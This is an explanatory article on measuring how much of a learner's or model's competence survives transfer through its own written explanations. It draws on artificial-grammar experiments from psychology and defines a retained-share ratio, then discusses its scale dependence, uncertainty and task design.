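# Measuring how much of a model's competence survives transfer through its own explanations

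## The artificial grammar experiments behind the question

People can often do a task better than they can explain it, and so can machine-learning models. To measure the difference, researchers can ask a person or model that has learned the task (the *source*) to write down the rules. They then give this text (the *explanation*) to a person or model that has not learned the task (the *recipient*) and compare the two scores on the same test. Because a recipient would get some answers right by guessing or by common sense, the comparison also needs the *untaught baseline*, which is a recipient's score on that test without the explanation.

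The design is older than language models. It comes from a long argument in psychology about whether people who correctly sort nonsense strings of letters know the rules they seem to be following.

In the early 1960s Arthur Reber, a graduate student at Brown University, occasionally talked with George Miller, a Harvard psychologist who was working with the linguist Noam Chomsky on formal grammars, which are sets of mathematical rules that generate the sentences of a language. As Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues recount in *Implicit Learning*, these grammars seemed so complex that it was hard to see how a child could acquire one. One answer was that children don't have to, because they are born with a universal grammar. Arthur Reber tried to observe the learning in the laboratory with a much simpler, made-up grammar, and published the results in 1967 as *Implicit Learning of Artificial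 Grammars*.

### Strings from a diagram

A finite-state grammar is a diagram of points, called states, joined by arrows that each carry a letter. A string is valid if its letters match, in order, those along a path of arrows from the first state to the last. Any other string is invalid. *Implicit and Explicit Learning in Psychology and SLA* (Sawyer, 1996), a review for researchers in second-language acquisition, reprints the 1967 diagram, which has six states. Every path begins at state 1 and ends at state 6.

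| State | Arrows leading out |
|---|---|
| 1 | T to state 2, P to state 3 |
| 2 | S back to state 2, X to state 4 |
| 3 | T back to state 3, V to state 5 |
| 4 | X to state 3, S to state 6 |
| 5 | P to state 4, V to state 6 |
| 6 | none; the string is complete |

The string TSSXXVV is valid. The T leads from state 1 to state 2, and the two S's loop back to state 2. The first X leads to state 4 and the second to state 3, then the first V leads to state 5 and the last to state 6. VSSXXVV is invalid because no arrow out of state 1 is labelled V. PV fails because it stops at state 5, one step short of state 6. TVV fails because only S or X can follow an opening T.

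Few short strings are valid. The five letters can form 125 three-letter strings, but only TXS and PVV are valid. The grammar's loops let valid strings grow without limit, so there are infinitely many of them. This makes the material useful for a test, because a learner who has memorized a couple of dozen examples will still meet new valid strings.

According to Sawyer, Reber also chose it because he wanted three properties: a structure too complex for people to work out while looking at examples, one that nobody had met before, and one so arbitrary that general knowledge of the world would not help. The second and third are important for a test of explanations, because a novice who sorts the strings well after reading someone's rules cannot have known the grammar already.

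### People who sort better than they can say

In the standard experiment, participants first study a set of valid strings, usually believing that they are taking a memory test. The experimenter then tells them for the first time that the strings followed a set of rules, and asks them to sort new strings into valid and invalid ones. People do this better than chance but generally fail to state the rules. Perruchet (2008), in a review also called *Implicit Learning*, reports that a vast number of later studies, using many variants of the task, confirm both findings.

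Reber concluded that the participants had absorbed the abstract structure of the grammar without using a conscious strategy, and that they could not put what they had learned into words. He called this process implicit learning. In 1969 he found support for it by changing the letters between study and test while keeping the grammar the same. By Sawyer's account, participants sorted the relabelled strings almost as well as the original ones, which they should not have been able to do if they had memorized particular letters.

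Evidence from patients also suggests that sorting does not depend wholly on facts a person could report. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain needed to form new memories of facts and events, leaves some patients unable to say much about anything that has happened since. Paul Reber and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which Knowlton, Ramus and Squire gave such patients the letter-string task and found their learning intact. This does not settle how healthy participants do the task, since they have both kinds of memory and may well use both.

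Scoring "better than chance" does not necessarily show learning. If half the test strings are valid, guessing should give 50 per cent, but people who had studied nothing could beat that if the valid strings looked tidier or more like what they expect of a rule. The obvious remedy is to test an untrained group as well. Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003), in *The Use of Control Groups in Artificial Grammar Learning*, agree that nominal chance may be a poor baseline but think this remedy is also unsound. Dienes and Altmann reply that their critics have tied the method to an implausible assumption, that training simply adds its effect to people's existing biases. They argue that learning can be inferred from a difference between trained and untrained groups without that assumption.

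The reply seems right for a test of explanations, at least about the basic inference. If recipients with the text do better than similar recipients without it, the text made a difference, whatever biases both groups brought. It is harder to turn the size of that difference into a measure of the source's competence.

### Knowledge that may not be rules

Reber's claim that people cannot state what they know drew two objections, and the experiment with novices avoids both.

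Nathan Brody made the first objection in 1989. He argued that Reber had assumed that whatever was missing from participants' reports was missing from their consciousness, when they might know more than they bother to mention. Brody wanted experimenters to press harder, for example by asking for another rule if the first was wrong, or by making the participant choose which feature of a string makes it valid. A later section covers whether direct questions recover more than an open request for rules. Either way, showing that someone has *no* conscious knowledge of a rule means proving a negative, a problem Paul Reber and colleagues call essentially intractable.

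The other objection is that the participants may never have learned the grammar at all. Lee Brooks suggested in 1978 that people store whole strings and accept new ones that resemble them. He and John Vokey later separated the effects of resemblance and validity by comparing strings that differed from a studied string in only one letter with strings that differed from every studied string in at least two. Resemblance raised acceptance whether or not a string was valid. Validity usually had a separate effect, so similarity to one remembered string could not fully explain the participants' judgments.

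Perruchet's preferred explanation is that people learn pairs of letters. Some pairs occur often in valid strings and others never do, and a person who has learned which are which will sort strings better than chance without knowing that a diagram exists. He and Chantal Pacteau tested this in 1990 by training some participants only on the pairs. When these participants sorted whole strings, their performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had studied whole strings. Later studies showed that learners also pick up which letters can begin and end a string, and where a given pair may occur.

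Reber's 1967 grammar illustrates what a learner can and cannot judge from such fragments. The string TVV begins and ends with permitted letters. Its pairs, TV and VV, both occur in the valid string PTVV, and so does the whole triple. A learner who knew only this would accept TVV, which is invalid because a V can never directly follow an opening T. To reject it, the learner would also need to know *where* TV may occur. Knowing fragments is enough to score comfortably above chance, but some errors remain.

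If people have learned fragments, marking their reports against the diagram is a bad way to find out what they can say. Perruchet describes a different task in which participants did arithmetic on four-digit numbers that each contained a single 3. The experimenters then showed them pairs of new numbers and asked which of each pair they had seen before. Participants favoured the numbers with a 3 but could report nothing pertinent about the 3. Numbers with exactly one 3 also have fewer repeated digits on average, and Wright and Burton showed in 1995 that at least part of what looked like unconscious knowledge of a rule came from participants rejecting numbers with repeats. If a participant had said "I avoided numbers with repeated digits", an experimenter listening for the word "three" would have scored that as ignorance, even though another person who followed the advice would have done better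 than chance.

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey had made a similar argument in 1984 using letter strings. They asked participants to mark the part of a string that made it ungrammatical, and concluded that each person has their own partial grammar, which overlaps with the real one enough to produce the observed scores. Reber objected that participants had judged the strings by other means and then made up these justifications on the spot. Dulany's group responded with a computer simulation in which guessed justifications were much less accurate than those of the real participants. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) could account for how people sorted strings from their judgements of isolated parts of strings, but not from the rules they freely reported.

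### Novices working from learners' instructions

In *Role of Implicit and Explicit Processes in Learning From Examples*, Mathews, Buss, Stanley and colleagues (1989) asked the more practical question of whether someone else could do the task using the learner's account, regardless of whether that account matched the diagram.

On each trial, their learners picked one string out of five. The score is the total number of grammar violations in the strings picked over five trials. Zero is perfect, and picking at random gives 10, or two violations per choice. This measure is finer than a count of right answers because a string with one wrong letter adds less to the score than a string with three.

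In the teach-aloud procedure, learners stopped after every 10 trials and recorded instructions for a partner they would never see. When an experimenter asks for "the rules", participants may think of an official answer, fail to find it and say nothing, but when they have to tell a stranger how to choose, they can offer a hunch, a favourite ending or a warning about a letter. A comparison with the diagram would discard these partial, homemade rules.

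The partners were real. Each *yoked subject* was a novice paired with one learner, who did the same task using only that learner's instructions. Three details of the arrangement matter for anyone who copies it:

- The yoked subjects received unedited transcripts. Had the experimenters tidied the wording or dropped contradictions, some of the credit for a good score would have belonged to them.
- Nobody told the yoked subjects whether their choices were right. With feedback they could have started learning the grammar for themselves, and their scores would have mixed the learner's knowledge with their own.
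- Control subjects did the task with nothing to go on. Their score is the untaught baseline.

Experiment 1 ran over several weeks and compared memory groups, who had to remember strings, with rule-discovery groups, who had to look for the rules behind them. Earlier results on this contrast conflicted. Reber had reported in 1976 that people who looked for rules sorted strings *worse* than people who memorized them, but Dulany's group found no difference when they tried to reproduce a later version of the result. The experiment also varied the letters. Some learners kept the same letter set, while others had to apply what they knew to a new one, as in Reber's 1969 study.

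The clearest figures come from the third week, for the rule-discovery group with one letter set, on strings that were new:

| Who did the task | Violations per five trials |
|---|---|
| Learners | 2.45 |
| Yoked subjects with the learners' instructions | 4.32 |
| Controls with nothing | 9.14 |
| Random choice | 10 |
| Perfect choice | 0 |

The learners averaged about 0.5 violations per choice. Their yoked partners, who followed the learners' instructions and were never shown a correct answer, averaged a little under 0.9, and the untaught controls averaged about 1.8. The instructions therefore cut violations to less than half the control level, but the partners still made about three-quarters more violations than the learners.

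These results fit neither side of the old argument. The transcripts were plainly useful, so knowledge of the grammar was not wholly beyond words. But if the learners had been sorting by rules they could simply recite, a partner given those rules should have come closer to their performance. Lack of effort cannot easily explain the gap, because this group had looked for rules from the start and had stopped every 10 trials to put them into words.

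The controls scored 9.14, close to the 10 that random choice would give. The difference may be noise, or valid strings may look slightly more orderly than the others even to people who know nothing about the grammar. Either way, measuring the yoked subjects' gain from 10 would credit the instructions with an improvement that the controls achieved without them. The next section divides the gain from instructions by the learners' own lead over the controls, a ratio called the retained share.

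### What the learners put into words

Learners tended to name the features that stand out: the beginnings of strings, the endings, and letters that repeat. Rules based on these features can exclude many invalid strings. In Reber's 1967 grammar, every valid string begins with T or P and ends with S or V. A novice who knew only those two facts could discard 105 of the 123 invalid three-letter strings and keep both valid ones. But the novice couldn't distinguish the remaining 18 invalid strings, such as TVV, from the valid ones. Advice about beginnings and endings helps a novice a lot at first and then no further, because the rest of the grammar concerns the middle of the strings.

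Mathews and colleagues also observed that learners seldom repeated earlier rules, which complicates interpreting the gap as knowledge that can't be put into words. As people do in conversation, learners told the partner something once and then moved on to whatever they had noticed since. A late transcript read alone therefore understates what the learner has been able to explain. An experimenter who wants all of a learner's rules has to combine the transcripts or ask for a complete restatement.

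The other concerns triples, runs of three letters that occur in valid strings. Learners put fewer valid triples into their rules than they produced in plain recall, so they left out some that they could remember and state. Perhaps they did not think of a bare sequence of letters as a rule, or perhaps there were too many to list. The difference between learner and partner therefore measures whatever the instructions left out, including knowledge the learner could have stated, so not all of it should be treated as unconscious.

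### Instructions for a partner with other letters

In the fourth week of Experiment 2, the learners had the harder task of writing instructions for a partner whose letter set they did not know. Almost everything in an ordinary transcript would be useless to such a partner, because an instruction like "Start with T" doesn't help someone whose strings contain no T.

The pattern of a string can survive a change of letters. If T, S, X and V are replaced with B, K, G and F, TSSXXVV becomes BKKGGFF. Both strings consist of a single letter followed by three doubles, which a learner could describe without naming any letters. Repeats, which learners were already inclined to mention, carry over easily. A permitted pair of different letters carries over only if the learner finds some way to describe its place in the string, and the rule about what may follow an opening T is even harder to state without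 naming a letter.

This variation separates applying what one has learned to new letters from explaining it well enough for someone else to do so. Perruchet lists the 1989 study among those in which participants still beat chance after the letters changed, so the learners themselves could transfer some of their knowledge. Writing the instructions demands more, since the learner has to identify the part of their knowledge that doesn't depend on the letters and describe it in terms a stranger can apply. A learner might be able to transfer the knowledge without being able to explain it. In that case, poor instructions would show only that the learner couldn't describe the pattern, and the learner's own score on new letters would be the evidence for whether they knew it.

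### A model in the learner's place

The source in this design can also be a model. The model learns the grammar from examples, takes a test on new strings, and writes instructions for another model or a human reader that has not seen the examples. The recipient then takes the same test with the instructions, and a comparable recipient takes it without them. As in 1989, the recipient gets the instructions unedited and receives no feedback. The three scores correspond to those of the learners, the yoked subjects and the controls.

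Applying these experiments to models avoids the old disputes about awareness. An experimenter can test whether a model's instructions work without deciding whether the model is conscious of anything or knowing how it stores what it has learned. The model may have learned the diagram, a set of examples or a table of letter pairs. If it can turn that into helpful advice, the recipient's score will rise.

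The psychologists' novices and learners were different people, and some of the gap between 2.45 and 4.32 may come from differences in their memory or their patience for a long transcript. With a model, the recipient can be a copy of the source from before it learned the task, an option the psychologists lacked. The two then differ only in that learning, so any gap between their scores is easier to trace to the text passed between them.

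## Computing the share of competence that transfers

Let T be the source's score on the test, E the score of a recipient given the explanation, and B the untaught baseline. The *transfer gap* is T − E, measured in the test's units. If the source gets 90 per cent of the answers right and the recipient gets 75 per cent, the gap is 15 percentage points.

The *retained share* divides the recipient's gain from the explanation by the source's lead over the untaught baseline:

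R = (E − B) / (T − B)

If the recipient would have scored 50 per cent without the explanation, its gain is 25 points and the source's lead over that unaided score is 40, so the retained share is 25/40, or about 0.63. A share of 0 means the explanation did not raise the recipient's score. A share of 1 means the recipient did as well as the source.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a second source scores 60 per cent, its recipient scores 55, and the untaught baseline is again 50. The gap is only 5 points, but the share is 5/10, or 0.5, which is lower than before. The source scored only 10 points above the baseline, so its recipient could not fall far behind. The gap is useful for deciding whether to use the explanation in place of the source, because it shows how many right answers would be lost. The share better measures how much of what a source has learned its explanation conveys.

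For error scores, where lower is better, the gap becomes E − T and the share becomes (B − E) / (B − T). Reversing both differences doesn't change the share, so error rates and accuracies give the same result. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses this form of the ratio for a different kind of teaching, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels.

That work took the ratio from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), where it is called "performance gap recovered". There, B is the weak model's score, E is the score of a strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and T is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when supervised by a GPT-2-level model.

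Their experiments also show how easily such a ratio can be inflated. When they used the correct labels to choose when to stop training, the ratio on language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. They note that this method is not valid. An experimenter who collects ten explanations and reports only the one whose recipient scored best on the test makes the same mistake. The explanation should be chosen using items that are not in the test.

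### The shares in the grammar experiments

For the third week of Experiment 1 by Mathews and colleagues, the transfer gap between the learners and their yoked partners is 4.32 − 2.45 = 1.87 violations per five trials. With the controls' 9.14 as the baseline, the retained share is

(9.14 − 4.32) / (9.14 − 2.45) = 4.82 / 6.69 = 0.72

The partners therefore achieved 72 per cent of the learners' advantage over the controls just by reading transcripts. If random choice, which gives 10 violations, replaces the controls as the baseline, the share rises slightly:

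(10 − 4.32) / (10 − 2.45) = 5.68 / 7.55 = 0.75

For Experiment 2, the share with random choice as the baseline is (10 − E) / (10 − T). It ranges from about 0.42 to 0.68 for new strings, and from about 0.20 to 0.42 when the learners did not know their partner's letter set. The comparable share in Experiment 1 is 0.75, so the instructions in Experiment 2 transferred a smaller share of competence even when both people used the same letters.

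The Experiment 2 shares are probably too high, and the lowest ones may be much too high, because a small error in the baseline can account for most of a small gain. Suppose a group of learners made 4 violations and the share against random choice was 0.20. Their partners must have made 10 − 0.20 × (10 − 4) = 8.8. If untaught people would have made 9.14, as the controls did in Experiment 1, the share falls to (9.14 − 8.8) / (9.14 − 4), or 0.07. The same correction lowers a share of 0.68 only to 0.63.

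The retained share depends on which strings are in the test, so a share of 0.72 does not mean that the learners stated 72 per cent of the grammar. Suppose again that a recipient knows only how valid strings in Reber's 1967 grammar begin and end. If half the test items are valid three-letter strings and the other half are drawn at random from the invalid ones, the recipient accepts every valid string and rejects 105/123 of the invalid ones, so its accuracy is about 93 per cent. With a perfect source and a baseline of 50 per cent, the retained share is 0.85. If the invalid items come only from the 18 invalid strings that begin and end correctly, such as TVV, the recipient accepts everything and scores 50 per cent, so the share falls to 0 even though the explanation is the same.

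### When source and recipient start at different levels

The standard share assumes that the source would have scored about B before it learned the task. This holds when the recipient is a copy of the source from before its training. It may fail badly when a person writes for a model, or a large model for a small one. In that case the experimenter can also test the source before it learns, call that score S, and divide by the source's own gain:

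R′ = (E − B) / (T − S)

Suppose a source improves from 60 to 90 per cent on a task, and its explanation raises a weaker recipient from 50 to 70. The standard share divides the recipient's 20-point gain by the source's final 40-point lead over the recipient's starting score, which gives 0.5. But the source already led by 10 points before it learned anything about the task, and we can hardly expect an explanation of what it learned to transfer those points. Dividing by the source's 30-point gain instead gives 0.67.

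The variant can also lower the share. If the source improves from 50 to 90 and the recipient from 70 to 80, the standard share is 10/20 = 0.5 and the variant gives 10/40 = 0.25. The lower value may be too low, because the recipient perhaps already knew some of what the explanation contained. The variant is appropriate for comparing the source's gain with the recipient's, but a value of 1 no longer means that the two perform equally well. Readers need all four scores to tell which of these situations applies.

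### Values below 0 and above 1

A negative share usually means that the explanation made the recipient worse at the task, perhaps by replacing a good hunch with a bad rule. A share can also be negative by chance when the explanation has no effect, since E then falls below B in about half of all experiments. Rounding negative shares up to 0 is a mistake because it would make the average over many useless explanations positive.

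The sign of the share is misleading when the source scores below the untaught baseline. With T = 48 per cent, B = 50 and E = 45, the share is (−5) / (−2) = 2.5, which looks excellent even though the source failed to learn and the explanation made performance worse. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the equivalent ratio as invalid in this case. If T equals B, the share is undefined because the denominator is zero.

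A share above 1 can be genuine. In *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026), a model trained to use new rules answered 87.5 per cent of a set of questions, and the untrained base model answered none. Given a sheet of the rules, the base model answered 98.3 per cent, a ratio of 98.3/87.5 = 1.12. This is not strictly a retained share, because the sheet was meant to supply the rules, not to test what the trained model could explain. But a source could also produce a share above 1 by writing down a correct rule that it applies unreliably itself. Other possible causes are a recipient that is better at the task once it has a hint, or an explanation that contains some of the answers. The ratio alone does not show which of these is the cause.

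### Why the scale matters

Let T = 0.99, E = 0.90 and B = 0.50. In accuracy, the retained share is 0.40/0.49 = 0.82. Psychologists often score this kind of task with d-prime instead, which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of any general tendency to answer "valid". It is calculated as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the proportion of valid strings that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of invalid strings they accept. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.99) is 2.33. If a source with 0.99 accuracy errs equally often on both kinds of string, its hit rate is 0.99 and its false-alarm rate is 0.01, so its d-prime is 4.65. On the same assumption, the recipient's d-prime is 2.56 and the untaught baseline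 is 0. The share is 2.56/4.65 = 0.55.

The same data give different relative gains in accuracy and d-prime. The step from 0.90 to 0.99 is less than a quarter of the step from 0.50 to 0.90 in accuracy, but about four-fifths as large in d-prime (2.09 against 2.56). This is because going from one error in ten to one in a hundred takes a big improvement in the ability to tell the items apart.

The choice can change which source has the larger share. The table adds a second source with T = 0.80, E = 0.70 and the same baseline. It also gives the shares for log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) and for bits of information about the correct label. All figures are calculated assuming equal numbers of valid and invalid items and equal error rates on both.

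| Scale | Share when T = 0.99, E = 0.90 | Share when T = 0.80, E = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| d-prime | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Log-odds | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Bits | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The first source explains itself better according to accuracy and bits, and the second according to d-prime and log-odds.

A difference between two differences in test scores can vanish or appear when the experimenter switches to another scale, even though both scales put every score in the same order. The psychologist Geoff Loftus described this general problem in 1978. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate it in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Psychologists who measure memory by the proportion of words recalled rarely know how that proportion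 translates into memory.

Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. A transformation that preserves the order of scores leaves shares of 0 and 1 unchanged and does not make a helpful explanation appear harmful. Two explanations from the same source, tested on the same items with the same baseline, also keep their ranking, because only E differs. Comparisons across sources or tasks can depend on the scale, so they need more care.

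Accuracy is the natural scale when each right answer has about the same practical value. D-prime suits valid-or-invalid judgements where recipients may differ in how readily they say "valid", but near a perfect score it becomes very sensitive to small differences in score. If the source above had scored 0.995 instead of 0.99, the share transferred would have dropped from 0.55 to 0.50 in d-prime but barely changed in accuracy. At 100 per cent, d-prime is infinite, and the experimenter has to apply a correction or use harder items.

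A score in bits can also mislead, because it can be high even when the receiver has misunderstood the concept. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses bits to measure how well a concept passes between two language models. One model labels texts according to a prompt, a second tries to reconstruct the prompt from the labels, and the researchers measure how much the labels produced by the two prompts reveal about each other. A receiver that got the concept exactly backwards would get a perfect score, because its labels would predict the original ones perfectly. The paper therefore reports balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of item) alongside bits. An experimenter who chooses the scale before seeing the results, and publishes T, E and B, lets readers check whether a conclusion holds on another scale.

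### How uncertain the ratio is

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Suppose T is 56 per cent, E is 55 and B is 52, each measured on 200 items. The share is (55 − 52)/(56 − 52) = 0.75. If the source had got six fewer items right, T would have been 53 per cent and the share would have been 3. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 points, and if the scores are independent, the standard error of T − B is about 5 points. The source's 4-point lead is smaller than its standard error, so we cannot conclude from this experiment that the source had anything to transfer.

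Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome, such as death, a more convenient marker can account for. One measure, the "proportion explained", also divides by an estimated effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) notes that this measure can exceed 1, and that its confidence intervals are wide unless the treatment effect is more than about four standard errors. By that standard, a source tested on 200 items with scores near 50 per cent would need a lead of about 20 points over the baseline. A source at 90 per cent with a baseline of 50 has a lead of nearly ten standard errors, well above the threshold.

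To put a confidence interval on the share, the experimenter has to allow for two sources of chance. Other source-recipient pairs would have given different results, and so would other test items. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) provides a method for data of this shape:

1. Make a table with a row for each source-recipient pair and a column for each test item. Each cell holds the source's result, the recipient's result with the explanation, and the recipient's result without it.
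2. Draw rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original table. Do the same with the columns.
3. Count each cell once for every combination of its row and column. If a pair comes up twice and an item three times, that cell counts six times.
4. Compute T, E and B from these cells, and then the share.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the shares form the interval.

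If the controls are separate people, as they were in 1989, the experimenter resamples them separately but uses the same resampled items for everyone. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for such data. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), resampling both rows and columns slightly overstates the variance, which is safer than understating it.

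The rows have to be separate pairs. Ten recipients who read one explanation provide good evidence about that explanation, but little about how well the source explains in general. Measuring that requires several explanations, and preferably several separately trained sources. Repeated runs of a model on the same question also don't count as separate questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, cites work in which accounting for such repetition more than tripled the standard errors. Testing everyone on the same items helps, because the experimenter can then analyze the differences in scores on each question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends.

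Within each resample, the scores should be averaged before dividing. Suppose three pairs have source leads of 40, 40 and 1 point and recipient gains of 28, 28 and 3. Their separate shares are 0.7, 0.7 and 3, which average 1.47, whereas the total gain divided by the total lead is 59/81, or 0.73. Burns and colleagues take the median across their language tasks, which also limits the influence of one extreme ratio. If T falls to B or below in more than a few resamples, the gain E − B and the transfer gap should be reported instead of the share, each with its own interval.

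### Whether the recipient makes the same mistakes

The retained share compares total scores, so it doesn't show whether the source and recipient answer the same items correctly. If each gets 80 of 100 items right, the share is 1 whether they miss the same 20 items or a completely different 20. If they miss the same items, the recipient seems to have learned the source's way of doing the task, but if their misses don't overlap, it has found another way that happens to work equally often.

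*Error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing people with image-recognition models, distinguishes these cases. It is a form of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two people agree on an item here if both are right or both are wrong. If each has 80 per cent accuracy and they make their errors independently, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of items. If they miss the same 20 per cent of items, they agree on every item and κ is 1. If no item is missed by both, they agree on 60 per cent and κ is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25.

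*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the two accuracies are equal, κ can be read as the proportion of responses that one party copied from the other, with the rest made independently. This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ, as they usually do in tests of explanations. With T = 0.99 and E = 0.90, the highest possible κ is only 0.17, even if the recipient misses every item that the source misses. If the source makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the recipient does. The estimate is also noisy. In the paper's simulations, the 95 per cent interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

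A simpler and often more useful figure is how often the recipient gives the source's answer on items the source gets *wrong*. Burns and colleagues measure agreement on these items separately to see whether strong models were copying their weak supervisors' mistakes. In the grammar task, a source that relies on letter pairs will wrongly accept TVV. If its explanation describes those pairs, a recipient who follows it should accept TVV too. A recipient who correctly rejects TVV must be using something else, which raises the recipient's score without showing that the explanation was better.

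This figure should be reported alongside the untaught recipient's agreement with the source. A copy of the source from before its training may share many of the source's habits, and would repeat some of its mistakes without reading the explanation. Only agreement above that level is evidence that the explanation passed the mistakes on. Both measurements are needed to test whether the explanation describes what the source does, but not to measure only how useful it is.

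### Counting an explanation in examples

Someone deciding whether to write instructions or collect more training data may prefer to know how many labelled examples would help the recipient as much as the explanation does, because it is not obvious what the retained share means for that decision.

This unit comes from *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021). At the time, researchers commonly adapted a language model to a classification task in one of two ways. They added a generic output layer and trained it on labelled examples, or they phrased the task in words so that the model answered by filling in a blank with a word such as "yes". Le Scao and Rush trained the same model both ways on between 10 examples and the full dataset, four times at each size, and plotted accuracy against the number of examples for each method. At any accuracy that both curves reach,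 the horizontal distance between them is how many fewer examples the model needed when the task was phrased in words. They averaged this distance by dividing the area between the curves by its height, which is the range of accuracies that both curves reach.

The wording was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth −424 examples, so it did harm. These numbers do not show why the wording helped. When Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words for MNLI with random first names, the model kept nearly all of its advantage over the generic output layer.

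A single reading from the recipient's learning curve may be enough to estimate how many examples an explanation is worth. Suppose the recipient scores 50 per cent with no examples, 58 with 4, 66 with 8, 74 with 16 and 80 with 32, and scores 72 with the explanation alone. Since 72 is three-quarters of the way from 66 to 74, the explanation is worth about 8 + 0.75 × 8 = 14 examples. If the source needed 500 examples to learn the task, comparing 14 with 500 may be more informative than the share of competence that transfers.

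One benefit of a single reading is that it depends very little on the scale of the scores. The recipient reaches the same performance in both cases, so expressing it as a d-prime value instead of 72 per cent affects only the interpolation between measured points. The averaged version does depend on the scale. Le Scao and Rush found that giving more weight to gains near the top of the curve increased the advantage on some tasks and reduced it on others.

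One lucky set of examples can distort the curve. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) sensibly uses ten fixed sets of prompt examples at each size above zero and reports the mean and spread over the ten sets. It tests 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, balances the labels where possible, and keeps the instructions the same throughout.

The count also depends on which examples are used. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares examples that fit several possible rules with examples that point clearly to one. For the same number of examples, the clear ones consistently gave higher accuracy. In the grammar task, TVV with the label "invalid" rules out far more wrong rules than another string that begins with a forbidden letter. An explanation worth 14 random examples might be worth only 5 chosen by a good teacher. The experimenter should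 therefore state how the examples were picked, and ideally pick them the way someone supplying examples instead of an explanation would.

An explanation's value can't always be expressed as a number of examples. Spangher and colleagues added four labelled examples to the definitions of 449 concepts that models had trouble conveying to each other. The examples raised the score by only 0.006 bits for two of the models and slightly lowered it for the three smaller ones. If a recipient's curve is that flat, a tiny change in E could change the result from 5 examples to 500. If the explanation takes the recipient above the highest point on the curve, the result can only be given as more than the largest number tested, such as "more than 32". Example equivalents are useful when the recipient improves steadily with more examples and someone could actually provide them. Otherwise, the gain in accuracy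 is easier to interpret.

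## Choosing a task the source has learned and the recipient has not

The retained share is meaningful only if the source has learned something that the recipient doesn't already know. A usable task meets these conditions:

- The source scores well above the untaught baseline.
- The recipient cannot guess the rule from general knowledge or remember it from its own training.
- The test items are new to the source, so it can't succeed just by remembering the answers to its examples.
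- Preferably, the experimenter knows the true rule, and the source's examples contain enough information to work it out.

Rules generated at random are the safest choice. A language model may have memorized Reber's 1967 grammar, whose diagram has been in print for decades. Made-up words also help, but only where real words would hint at the rules. In *Hero's Journey*, a set of text games by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), players must work out rules such as which weapon defeats a guardian of a given class and role. Replacing words like "ranger" with nonsense syllables made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini's performance, because the rules were unrelated to the words' meanings.

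The same games show why the examples must be sufficient to identify the rule. Suppose a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon and its role determines the colour. If the source sees only that a ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon and a captain who is a chirurgeon requires a short purple one, it can't tell whether size depends on class or role. It could sensibly choose the wrong one, and a grader who compared its explanation with the true rule would mistake this for a failure to explain. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by including examples in which one attribute changes while the other stays the same.

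### How the source gains its competence

The easiest method is to put labelled examples in the source's prompt. The recipient can then be the same model without the examples. But the examples are still in the source's prompt when it writes the explanation, so it can copy them into the text or work out a rule that it never used when answering.

Models may state the rule badly even with the examples in view. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) showed four open models from 2024 and early 2025 100 or 200 labelled examples. Each example had seven or eight attributes set to low, medium or high, and at most four of them affected the label. Liu and colleagues checked that only one rule fitted the examples. The models labelled new items with 67 to 83 per cent accuracy, but the rules they stated were only 50 to 63 per cent accurate on the same items. The models tended to list nearly every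 attribute as relevant, and none ever named exactly the right set.

Half of the test items belonged to each class, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. The stated rules kept between 0 and 39 per cent of the models' lead over guessing, and less than 10 per cent in eight of the twelve combinations of model and rule type. These figures are not quite retained shares, because no separate recipient used the rules. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) similarly reports that models largely could not apply structure they had picked up from a prompt to other tasks.

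The source can learn the task through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. The source then explains the task without the examples in its prompt, and the original model can serve as the recipient. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that a model fine-tuned only on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write down the function's definition.

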